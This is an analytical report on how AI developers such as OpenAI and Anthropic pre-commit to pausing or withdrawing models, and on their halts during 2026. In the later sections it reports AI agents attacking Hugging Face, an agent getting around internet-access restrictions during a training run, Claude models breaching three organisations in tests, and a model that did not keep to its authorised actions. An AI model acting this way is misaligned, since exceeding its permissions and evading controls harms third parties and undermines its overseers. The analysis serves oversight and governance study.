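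The rule applies when OpenAI trains or tests models with tools, if the models are at least as capable as one it calls Sol. OpenAI requires the same monitoring whenever its more powerful Astra model uses tools. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported the same terms.

Nobody has to prove that the danger is real before work stops, and if the teams are still arguing after half an hour, they should pause. The Challenger engineers faced the opposite burden of proof and were overruled because they could not show that launching was unsafe. OpenAI had applied reasoning similar to the pause rule earlier that month, when it tightened controls on Astra because it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached its Critical danger level.

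The half-hour also prevents many needless pauses. Suppose 100 alarms arrive, 5 of them real, and the teams can clear 80% of the false ones within the half-hour. They then pause 24 activities instead of 100, but the five dangerous activities each run for up to 30 minutes longer. That delay may be acceptable for a slow problem, but an attack by software could be over by then.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system first detecting something, so up to an hour could pass before a pause even if the company meets both targets.

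The published description doesn't include a rule for settling disagreements among the three teams. Suppose each team, judging independently, would wrongly clear a real alarm 10% of the time. The chance of a wrong clearance is 27% if any one team can clear the alarm alone, but 0.1% if all three must agree. OpenAI could fix this omission by stating that any one team's doubt requires a pause.

"Expected to" is also weaker than "must", and the passage doesn't include a deputy or a condition for restarting. The rule is still much better than a promise to respond quickly, because anyone with the records can check whether the teams paused on time.

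### A complete rule for a misuse shock

OpenAI's 30-minute rule covers the company's own work. A misuse shock involves customers, so a rule for it must also protect people who depend on the model. The following rule is invented, and a real developer would need to adjust its numbers.

| Part of the rule | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Credible evidence from two separate sources that people are using the model to disrupt a hospital, power grid or water supply |
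| Decider | The safety duty officer |
| Deputy | The security duty officer, who takes over if the safety officer hasn't answered within 10 minutes |
| Action | Close the attackers' accounts. If that doesn't end the misuse, withdraw the feature they are using, or the whole model if necessary, but keep access for a list of essential customers |
| Deadline | 60 minutes after the trigger |
| Default | If nobody has decided by the deadline, the feature comes off sale automatically and stays off |
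| Restart condition | Testers from outside the product team show that the repair works, and the head of safety and the chief executive both sign. A second request needs new evidence |
| Record | The times, evidence, decisions and objections, which go to the board's safety committee within 24 hours |

A committee of five leaders reviews each stop the next morning. It can widen the stop by majority vote, but it can't lift the stop unless the restart condition is met. If the committee has no majority, the head of safety decides how wide the stop should be.

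At 2:10 on a Saturday morning, a hospital reports that attackers have locked its patient records using software the model helped write. At 2:25 the company's own staff find matching requests from several accounts, which is the second source. The safety duty officer doesn't answer, so the deputy takes over at 2:35. The deputy closes the accounts at 2:50, but the attackers open new ones. At 3:05 the deputy withdraws the model's coding feature from everyone except the essential customers. The decision delay, from the hospital's report to the withdrawal, is 55 minutes.

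The committee meets at nine. The heads of safety and security want to withdraw the whole model, the heads of product and sales want the coding feature back, and the head of research wants more tests before doing either, so no option has the three votes it needs. Under the rule, the feature stays off while they disagree, and the head of product gains nothing by prolonging the argument. If the feature were still available, the same disagreement would keep it available, and the attackers would already have had almost six more hours to use it.

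The head of safety must now decide how much to stop. Dessein (2007), in *Why a Group Needs a Leader*, uses a theoretical model to argue that committees often decide better when a leader makes the final choice than when they vote, partly because members spend less time arguing for their own advantage. The head of safety finds no evidence of misuse beyond the coding feature, so she leaves the rest of the model on sale. When she asks what would justify a restart, the committee agrees to test a repaired version with 200 attempts to repeat the attackers' method.

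On Sunday afternoon the method still works in 3 of the 200 attempts, and the head of safety refuses to sign. The head of product asks the chief executive to restart anyway. The chief executive could probably give that order, but it would openly break the rule and appear in the record that goes to the board, so he decides to wait. By eleven on Monday the engineers have improved the repair, and all 200 attempts fail. Because the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, the head of safety and the chief executive agree to restore the feature to established customers at noon and to everyone else a day later. Established customers have gone without it for about 57 hours.

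If neither duty officer had answered, the feature would have come off sale without them at 3:25, 20 minutes later than it did. If the attackers had taken over an essential customer's account, the deputy would have had to cut off that customer too, and the customer would have needed a substitute ready.

The two sources could also have been wrong. Suppose investigators find on Wednesday that the attackers had used another company's model, and that the matching requests came from security researchers studying the attack. The company would have lost a weekend's sales of one feature for nothing. It could still see from the record that the deputy had the evidence the rule required and acted before the deadline. If the company punishes the deputy anyway, the next duty officer will probably wait for a third source.

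## What have AI developers committed to do in advance?

The invented rule for a misuse shock specified a trigger, a decider, a deadline and a default. An outsider can check a real safety framework for the same parts. Of Google's and Meta's frameworks of February 2025, neither names a single person or body as the decider. OpenAI and Anthropic have published firmer promises, though Anthropic has since withdrawn its main one.

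### OpenAI's promise to halt

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set two danger levels in each of three areas:

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | The model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | The model lets an expert develop a new and highly dangerous threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
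| Cybersecurity | The model automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits flaws that matter in practice | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable engineering assistant | The model outperforms human research scientists, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

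In the first two areas, OpenAI promises to have safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches High. In the third, a model that reaches High requires only tighter security. If a model reaches Critical in any of the three areas, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI's commitment to halt is a pre-committed decision rule because it names the action beforehand. The condition for restarting is less clear. Under a literal reading, OpenAI could end the halt by writing down what a Critical standard requires. But another passage requires a Critical model to have sufficient safeguards throughout its development, so writing the standard is probably not enough. On either reading, OpenAI sets the standard that its own model must meet.

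One of the two triggers for self-improvement would also come late. Suppose a model speeds up research fivefold and OpenAI waits three months to confirm that the speed-up lasts. By the time the halt begins, the company has made 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate. The other trigger, an AI that outperforms human research scientists, could come sooner, but people are likely to argue about whether a model has reached it.

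OpenAI sets threshold scores in advance for its automated tests, but a score above the threshold only prompts the Safety Advisory Group to make a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. This protects the company from a faulty test. Unlike the 7% trigger on American stock exchanges, it also lets leaders who dislike the result dispute it.

| Part of the rule | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) |
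|---|---|
| Trigger | A model reaches High or Critical in one of the three areas |
| Who judges | The Safety Advisory Group advises, and the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision |
| Action | At High, safeguards before release, or tighter security for self-improvement; at Critical, "halt further development" |
| Deadline | None |
| If the judges disagree | The group's chair decides for the group, and the chief executive can decide without it |
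| Escape clause | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones |
| Who may amend it | The chief executive or a designee, after hearing the advisory group |
| Who checks | The board's Safety and Security Committee; outside testers "when available and feasible" |

OpenAI can use the escape clause only if it rigorously confirms what the rival has done, judges that lower safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly admits the change, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The last condition is weak on its own. If OpenAI blocks 99% of dangerous requests and the rival blocks 50%, OpenAI could drop to 60% and still meet it. The condition about overall risk is stricter, but OpenAI itself judges whether it is met.

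Having to announce the change makes using the clause embarrassing, so it works like the penalties in Lohmann's and in Flood and Isard's models. However, when OpenAI's advisory group assesses whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. A rival's careless release could therefore make weaker safeguards look acceptable without OpenAI invoking the clause or announcing a change.

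### Shocks that the framework does not fit

OpenAI built the framework around what a model can do, so it suits capability shocks better than the other two kinds. The passage relevant to a misuse shock covers evidence that safeguards are not working. It commits OpenAI to checking the information and reviewing whether the safeguards are sufficient, but not to withdrawing anything while the review continues.

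The closest entries to containment incidents are in a second list, "Research Categories", which covers dangers that OpenAI is still studying. They include a model's ability to act for long periods without direction and the possibility that it will undermine its safeguards. The listed responses are mostly further reports or stronger evidence that the safeguards will hold, and they do not include a halt.

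OpenAI also assigns High and Critical levels only to dangers that can be measured. This makes sense for a rule that relies on tests, but it leaves even a serious danger without a trigger if nobody can yet measure it. The framework's fast track for urgent risks partly fills this gap by getting the problem to the advisory group quickly, but it doesn't set in advance what happens next.

The 2025 version also gave lower priority to safety drills, which OpenAI said it was replacing with continuous attempts to break its own safeguards. Those attempts can reveal a weak safeguard, but they don't give executives practice deciding whether to withdraw a product in an emergency.

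The LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the framework's attention to models that misbehave inside the company. But it objected that OpenAI rarely stated how confident it had to be that a safeguard worked, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That criticism is fair for the High level, where almost everything depends on the word "sufficiently", but too harsh for the Critical level, where an outsider could at least tell whether development had stopped.

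### A rewrite still to come

The Critical level became a practical question in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" such capabilities in Astra. The framework does not settle whether that counts as reaching Critical. OpenAI has elsewhere described treating models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out. If it did the same here, the rule required a halt until OpenAI had specified a Critical standard. The 2025 text contains detailed controls only for High, so OpenAI would have had to write its restart condition after the halt was triggered, while a valuable model was on hold.

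Constantin reported that on 18 August OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from December 2023. The new version had apparently not appeared by mid-November, and OpenAI's newsroom page, *Safety*, does not list it among the items from 7 October to 9 November. On 18 November OpenAI described new requirements, including "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The company has therefore changed its practice faster than its main published rule. That may be sensible in an emergency, but it makes it harder for outsiders to check whether OpenAI is keeping its promises.

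### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

Anthropic's earlier promise was simpler. The company summed up its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect that May, as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The default was to stop, and anyone who wanted to continue had to show that the measures were in place.

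Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this. Under the new terms, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

Anthropic (2026) said it had learned the benefits and shortcomings of its Responsible Scaling Policy from two years of experience, and that it wanted to make its decisions more transparent. One shortcoming was that earlier versions had mixed what Anthropic would do by itself with what it thought the whole industry should do. The new version separates the two. Anthropic also found its capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*.

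The complaint about ambiguity is valid, because people will argue about an unclear trigger instead of acting on it. That is a reason to write clearer thresholds, but it doesn't explain why the company should pause only when it is ahead. The reason for that condition is competition, and Semafor described it that way in its headline.

The new condition makes the promise much narrower. Suppose there is a 20% chance in any year that Anthropic finds a danger it can't yet control, and that it has a significant lead 30% of the time. If the two are independent, the old promise would require a pause in 20 years out of 100, and the new one in only 6. They probably coincide more often than that, since the leading company tends to meet new dangers first. But Amodei has said that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its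 latest AI model over safety concerns*. If a significant lead means more than that, the condition would seldom be met.

Someone also has to judge how far ahead of its rivals the developer is. Rivals keep their unreleased models secret, so leaders who want to carry on can argue that a competitor may be close behind, and nobody involved in the decision can disprove it. The dispute would then shift from the danger to a rival's progress, about which the safety team has no special knowledge.

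The replacement relies more on publishing information. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of goals, regular Risk Reports and outside reviews of those reports. Notes on the safety levels around which Anthropic had organised the older policy are now in an appendix, and another appendix covers commitments related to competitors.

A Risk Report is useful to the audience that Lohmann thought necessary to hold a promise-maker to its word, but it comes too late to guide anyone through a shock. Anthropic's report of 14 August 2026 covered events up to 15 July, so readers would have learned of a sudden danger a month or more after Anthropic had to deal with it.

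Anthropic also changes the policy often. It went from version 3.0 to 3.4 in less than five months, whereas the first version lasted more than a year. A rule offers little protection in a crisis if its makers are used to amending it this often, though frequent revision may simply mean that the company corrects mistakes quickly.

Critics doubt the commitments that remain. In June 2026 Anthropic pledged to slow down, but only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* called this a pledge that "never has to be kept", because one of the rivals would always refuse. In November Amodei wrote that a pause was "both infeasible and undesirable", but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, found no explanation of how Amodei would discover this and then act on it.

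The second criticism is stronger. Amodei's trigger is a change in what the leaders believe, which no test result can force and no outsider can observe. Anthropic argues that saying honestly what it will do is better than making a promise it would break. That is true, and narrowing a promise in February does less damage than abandoning it later in an emergency. But product teams have less reason to prepare safeguards early when the promise depends on rivals. Under the old promise, they could expect to be stopped if the safeguards weren't ready.

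### Fourteen days before a model helps build the next

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced a new rule with a much clearer trigger. For 14 days after Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the state of the art, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. In those 14 days it may use the model for security and safety research once it has confirmed that internal use is safe, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

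Amodei is worried about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better successors without human involvement, and those successors build better ones still. He thinks models can't do this yet but may be able to soon. The wait also gives human researchers time to study the new model before it starts to influence the next one.

This rule imposes a provisional stop on every new frontier model when its training run ends. Unlike most of the rules discussed so far, it doesn't depend on an alarm, so no one has to prove that the model is dangerous, and no faction can delay the stop by asking for another test.

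How much the wait slows development depends on how fast development is. Suppose a new model doubles the speed of research, and Anthropic keeps using the old model during a 14-day wait. In that time, the company makes as much progress as it would have made in seven days with the new model, so it loses seven days.

| Time to develop the next model with the new model's help | With no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 75-day wait |
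|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 120 days | 127 days | About 158 days |
| 20 days | 20 days | 27 days | 40 days |

The 14-day wait adds about 6% at the slower pace and 35% at the faster pace. This supports Amodei's description of it as a step towards a speed limit, since it has little effect when development is slow. In the last cell, however, the old model finishes the job alone in 40 days, before the 75-day wait is over, so a waiting period can't do much if the previous model could already build a successor.

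Anthropic's two-week wait is also much shorter than the one Amodei recommends. He wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, and he said Anthropic might lengthen its own wait. A regulator could extend the period under his proposed law, whereas Anthropic's wait ends on schedule whatever the people studying the model have found. If they are still worried at that point, they must persuade someone to act.

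Tech Trenches points out two weaknesses: outsiders can't see whether Anthropic keeps to the rule, and Anthropic itself decides which research counts as capabilities and which as safety. The second is serious because the same work can often serve both. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably improves safety, but it also makes the model better at research. A team under pressure could truthfully describe much of its work as safety work.

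Outside evaluators could reduce both problems if they had access to records of how staff used the model. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices. Amodei wants such evaluators to have access similar to what employees have, but thezvi argues that developers have not fully provided it, partly to protect their trade secrets.

Anthropic announced another delay in the same essay, moving the start of its next model's initial training from November to January. It will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on security and safety. Scripps News reported that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic alone decides whether it has made enough progress to start the training, and nobody outside the company knew the original date. As Tech Trenches notes, however, Anthropic had told prospective shareholders in October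 that it was delaying the training by more than a month. A false statement to investors can have legal consequences, which is the one outside check on the delay and a kind that safety frameworks lack.

### Deadlines for telling the authorities

Governments have begun to turn some of these voluntary promises into duties. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, compare the main ones:

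| Rule | Deadline for reporting an incident | What it requires beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours for safety incidents | Publish a safety framework and put it into practice |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, and other limits for other harms | Write a framework with levels of risk and points at which to test again |

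New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The EU code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Companies that don't sign must show this by other means.

The deadlines in the middle column are for reporting an incident, not for responding to it. Suppose staff discover at 10 p.m. on Friday that attackers are using a model to disable a hospital's equipment, and that patients may die. If the deadline is counted from that moment, the company must tell California by 10 p.m. on Saturday. It could leave the model on sale all Saturday and still meet that deadline.

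Reporting can still lead to a faster response. The authorities may be able to warn other hospitals, and executives who know they must explain themselves within a day have a reason to act before then. Under the EU code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less afraid to send one. But the people best able to handle the crisis may spend its first hours drafting a report with lawyers, so a developer should give that job to someone else.

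The rules in the right-hand column can require a particular response, but only indirectly. California requires a developer to follow its own framework, so if the framework includes a promise to halt, keeping that promise becomes a legal duty. But the developer writes the framework and can decide how much to promise.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written separate documents to meet legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to comply with California's law, and said that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the worst risks. The new document's highest cybersecurity level closely matches the Critical level in the older one but omits the instruction to halt development. In the new document, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. The company also says that the two documents together describe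 its practices, so a regulator who wanted to enforce the halt might first have to argue that the older document counts under the law.

Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for California alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to thezvi, who takes this as a sign that companies will tell the authorities one thing and do another. A kinder explanation is that lawyers advise companies against making voluntary promises enforceable, and that companies will promise more in a voluntary document if they can keep it separate from the legal one. Under either explanation, the legally enforceable document is the one that promises less.

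OpenAI's legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, is also easy to change. The company's legal department oversees updates, and important ones go to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight". OpenAI then publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days. It could therefore loosen a rule, rely on the looser version the next day and publish its reasons four weeks later. Publishing changes before they take effect would make this much harder during a shock.

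Amodei's proposals would go further than any of these rules. He wants developers to assess risks before they start training a new model or use it internally, as well as before they release it. He also wants the authorities to be able to block training or use when a model's safeguards don't match its capabilities. Unlike a duty to report, this would let someone outside the company stop work. The authorities could also veto any restart, as the American regulator could with AstraZeneca's vaccine trial.

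### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Donald Trump on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, as NDTV Profit's *‘Robust Internal Control’* (2026) reported.

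These measures establish who watches the company, but they don't specify what it must do when a model turns out to be dangerous. An auditor can check afterwards whether a duty officer followed the plan, and a good audit may persuade the company to improve the plan. But a company can pass the audit and still be unable to act if its plan gives nobody the authority to withdraw a model at night. A board committee could help more if it can meet within hours and has the power to order a stop.

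### Safety frameworks as emergency planning

Zhang and colleagues propose treating safety frameworks as part of a country's emergency planning. Chinese law divides disaster management into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for early signs, response, and rebuilding. In February 2025, China's national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.

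The researchers argue that frameworks fit the first two phases, preparation and monitoring. A developer prepares by announcing which capabilities it will test for and what it will do at each threshold. It then monitors by running the tests at set intervals, which gives early warning. The researchers want Chinese regulators to require both the tests and the frameworks.

In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a framework for AI developers with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. When a model approaches a yellow line, the developer adds protection and oversight before continuing. Crossing a red line can lead to limits on development or release. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies promised to test their models before release and fix problems promptly, and five more signed an updated version the following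 July. But these commitments are voluntary, and the Chinese government's existing rules mostly concern content and ordinary security, not catastrophes.

The proposal's main advantage is that it would put the thresholds into a system officials already know how to use. An early warning could go to people with the authority and resources to act on it, instead of staying inside the company. But tests at set intervals can miss a danger that appears between them, and officials used to floods may not know what to do with a test score.

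Zhang and colleagues' approach also leaves the hardest part of a sudden shock, responding once it has begun, to other plans. They compare the approach to fire-resistant building codes, which prevent fires, rather than fire escapes, which limit losses after one starts. For the later phases, Chinese guidelines from September 2025 sort AI incidents into four levels of severity and suggest how companies should respond.

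OpenAI's counterpart to those guidelines is its incident response plan. The public summary covers how staff judge an incident's severity and notify the right teams, but it gives no time limit, unlike OpenAI's separate 30-minute rule.

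## What did AI developers do in the shocks of 2026?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic halted, delayed or held back work at least ten times. Many of these decisions followed containment incidents, the kind of shock that OpenAI's main framework covered least well. Outsiders can often work out when a decision took effect but seldom who made it, because both companies usually write that "we" paused something.

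### The breach at Hugging Face

OpenAI had already paused access to one model before it learned of the breach. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the model, which was built for long tasks and was in limited internal use. It failed in ways that OpenAI's tests didn't measure, and the company paused access to it. OpenAI then wrote new tests, gave users more control over the model and restored limited access. No existing test could have triggered the pause, so somebody had to notice the failures and judge them serious. The pause also caused little disruption, because the model had no customers.

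OpenAI published that account on 20 July, the same day it found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. The attack took place on 11–13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI announced its own part on 21 July, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

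The length of OpenAI's delay depends on which warning it is measured from. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents nine days after it began and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) dates the first signs much earlier, which would make the delay several weeks, and OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI added that it was judging with hindsight, which is fair, since a company that runs thousands of tests will see many odd results that lead to nothing. Even so, Hugging Face, the victim, raised the alarm publicly before OpenAI did.

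OpenAI then paused every research run in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. OpenAI says it did this "immediately following" the incident, which presumably means once it knew it was involved. Because the pause covered all such runs, nobody had to establish which one was at fault before ordering it.

No rule in the Preparedness Framework called for such a halt, though OpenAI's incident response plan let teams contain an incident. A review before release would have helped little either, because the problem came mainly from a research model that OpenAI used only internally, according to Axios.

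OpenAI soon restored a restricted way of running code, then judged each paused job separately instead of setting one restart date for all of them. Some jobs resumed quickly, and others needed changes first. This let the company lift the pause where it was doing the least good, but a board or an outsider would find many small restart decisions harder to follow than one large one.

### Astra and the Critical level

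OpenAI made its next major decision much faster, after testing Astra, then unreleased, for a few days. According to a statement it published on 7 August, OpenAI decided on the night of 6 August, based on the test results and experts' assessments, that it could not rule out Astra having a Critical ability to carry out cyberattacks. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and planned further tests with government agencies and outside safety organisations.

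The framework probably helped. It already defined the danger and specified who should judge it, so the staff didn't have to invent a standard while looking at alarming results. But OpenAI was also unusually alert after July, and Astra had no paying users to complain, so we can't tell from one quick decision how much of the speed came from the framework.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. That fits OpenAI's promise to protect a Critical model during development. But the framework also called for a halt at Critical, and OpenAI didn't stop all work on Astra. By 18 August, some training and testing had met the new controls, while many other jobs had yet to move to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research first.

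The framework doesn't make clear whether "cannot rule out" counts as reaching Critical, so OpenAI may have been required to halt fully or may have done more than it had to. The leaders who got to choose between these readings would themselves lose from a halt.

OpenAI formally placed Astra at the Critical level on 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Two days later it began offering the model to a limited set of organisations, as AFP reported in *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). This first release came 27 days after the public warning, so the finding can't have delayed Astra by much more than that. The version on general sale refuses advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, the kind of safeguard the framework was meant to produce.

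### Two weeks without training, and a longer hold

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, on its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI said it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

The announcement gives no start date for the two-week pause, but its wording suggests the pause had already ended. If so, it began by 4 August, before the Astra finding, and the Critical rule can't have triggered it. The breach at Hugging Face is a more likely cause, though OpenAI cites both the breach and the Astra finding as reasons for slowing down. OpenAI used the pause to strengthen its research systems, test them against attacks and extend its monitoring.

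OpenAI set a loose condition for restarting the large run. It first wanted to see how models behaved in smaller training runs, check its safeguards and collect more evidence of *alignment*, meaning that a model does what its developers intend and accepts human oversight. According to *Path to Astra*, it restarted the run on 28 August, ten days after publishing that condition. Starting small is sensible, but OpenAI never said how much evidence would be enough, so outsiders cannot tell whether the evidence became convincing or the company decided that it had waited long enough.

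OpenAI wrote that these stops caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. The two-week pause affected models meant for sale, so product teams presumably lost more from it than safety teams did. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement whether anyone objected.

### The stop of 20 September

On 20 September an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around a restriction on internet access. Staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

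OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically. When it didn't, people became confused about whether it should stop at all, and it continued by default while staff worked out what the plan required of them. This failure differed from a deadlock between factions, because nobody is known to have argued for continuing.

OpenAI had introduced its 30-minute rule only a month earlier. If the September alert was serious enough for the rule to apply, staff took about five times as long as it allowed.

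The expected automatic stop may have weakened the human rule. A reviewer who believes that software will halt anything dangerous can assume that a run is safe because it is still going. OpenAI could prevent this by adding an instruction that the person on duty must stop any run the software hasn't stopped within the half-hour.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that in November the company introduced Control Room, a faster way to halt work that takes effect less than a minute after the decision to stop. Control Room would have saved little time on 20 September if, as seems likely, staff spent most of the two and a half hours deciding.

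### A pause of eleven days, or fewer

After stopping the run that had set off the alarm, OpenAI decided to pause all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models because, it said, the incident had exposed a gap in its controls. Other runs presumably depended on the same controls, so stopping only the first run would have left the others exposed to the same fault. No published rule required a pause this wide.

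News reports differed over the cause of the pause. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026), connected it to incidents over the summer involving American government websites. OpenAI's own report ties it to 20 September. The restart condition fits OpenAI's explanation better, because the company said it would resume once it had confirmed that the newly discovered gap was closed and had done further attack tests.

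OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That figure is consistent with counting from 20 September, when OpenAI stopped the single run. The company decided on the wider pause later and had announced it by 25 September, so the wider pause lasted between 6 and 11 days.

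The restart condition was clearer than the one for the large run in August, but half of it required only that OpenAI complete "additional" testing, whatever the tests found. The tests found real weaknesses, including ways for agents to reach the internet. OpenAI reported fixing them before it restarted, and judged for itself that the fixes were good enough.

Outside reviewers had only a limited part in OpenAI's decision to resume frontier training. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that they had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had repaired the weaknesses affecting its main safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Their review can't serve as independent approval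 of the restart.

OpenAI treated the model in the affected run more severely, announcing that it would never resume training it, even though the training had already been penalising the behaviour correctly. The restart condition didn't require this. The company gave up whatever it had spent on the run, which is some evidence that its leaders took the incident seriously, though it hasn't published the size of that loss.

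OpenAI turned part of what it improvised in September into a standing requirement within about six weeks. On 28 September, three days before the restart, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a developer should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. OpenAI was still writing the framework that would make this a rule. Raj reported that by November every research job using agents had to be linked to an approved safety case.

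### GPT-6.1 Astra stays on the shelf

OpenAI had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October, but news emerged on 28 September that it had shelved the release. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

KTVU attributes the decision to safety concerns voiced by OpenAI's researchers. This is the closest evidence in the record of a staff warning changing an outcome. But KTVU doesn't name the researchers, identify anyone who wanted to go ahead, or say whether there was an argument or how long it lasted.

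The researchers only had to keep GPT-6.1 Astra from being released, and holding back a new model does not reduce sales of an existing product. The leadership would have faced a much harder choice if the model had already had millions of users when the researchers raised the same concerns. The case is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI's researchers could get a model withdrawn.

The Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI's leaders decide on releases, so they had the authority to hold the model back. The framework's tests for dangerous capabilities didn't obviously require them to, since the problem was more the model's behaviour than its capabilities. KTVU reports only that OpenAI needed to balance the model's ability against its unauthorised behaviour, which isn't a test the model could pass or fail.

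### Anthropic looks back, then pauses

Anthropic found its own incidents by reviewing records of 141,000 past evaluation runs. On 30 July, it announced that Claude had broken into three organisations. The breaches dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). If nobody at Anthropic had noticed them earlier, the delay of three months or more happened because nobody had checked the records, and a rule about who decides would not have shortened it.

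Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in mid-August Anthropic argued that its guardrails prevented the misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. On 31 August Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

If those weeks had already passed by 31 August, Anthropic's training pause was under way while the company was explaining why it didn't need one. Both statements could still be accurate, because Anthropic paused only certain training environments, while OpenAI paused its latest models intended for release. But readers of the August article would probably have assumed that Anthropic wasn't pausing any training.

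In February, Anthropic had dropped the general promise to pause from its policy, so these halts seem to have been voluntary. After an October safety report described Claude exceeding its tasks in tests, the company stopped giving models live internet access by default in internal tests, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic and OpenAI Employees Raise Safety Concerns Over Unreleased AI Models*. CoinGape mainly covers cryptocurrency, and its account of the change is brief. If its account is right, the new default has an advantage over a pause because staff don't have to decide under pressure when to end one.

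### A delay without an alarm

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, which the company called a preventive measure, according to Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?* (2026). No particular incident prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and to align the model better with human intentions. It had found and repaired more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its own systems, which suggests that the search was thorough and that the problem was large.

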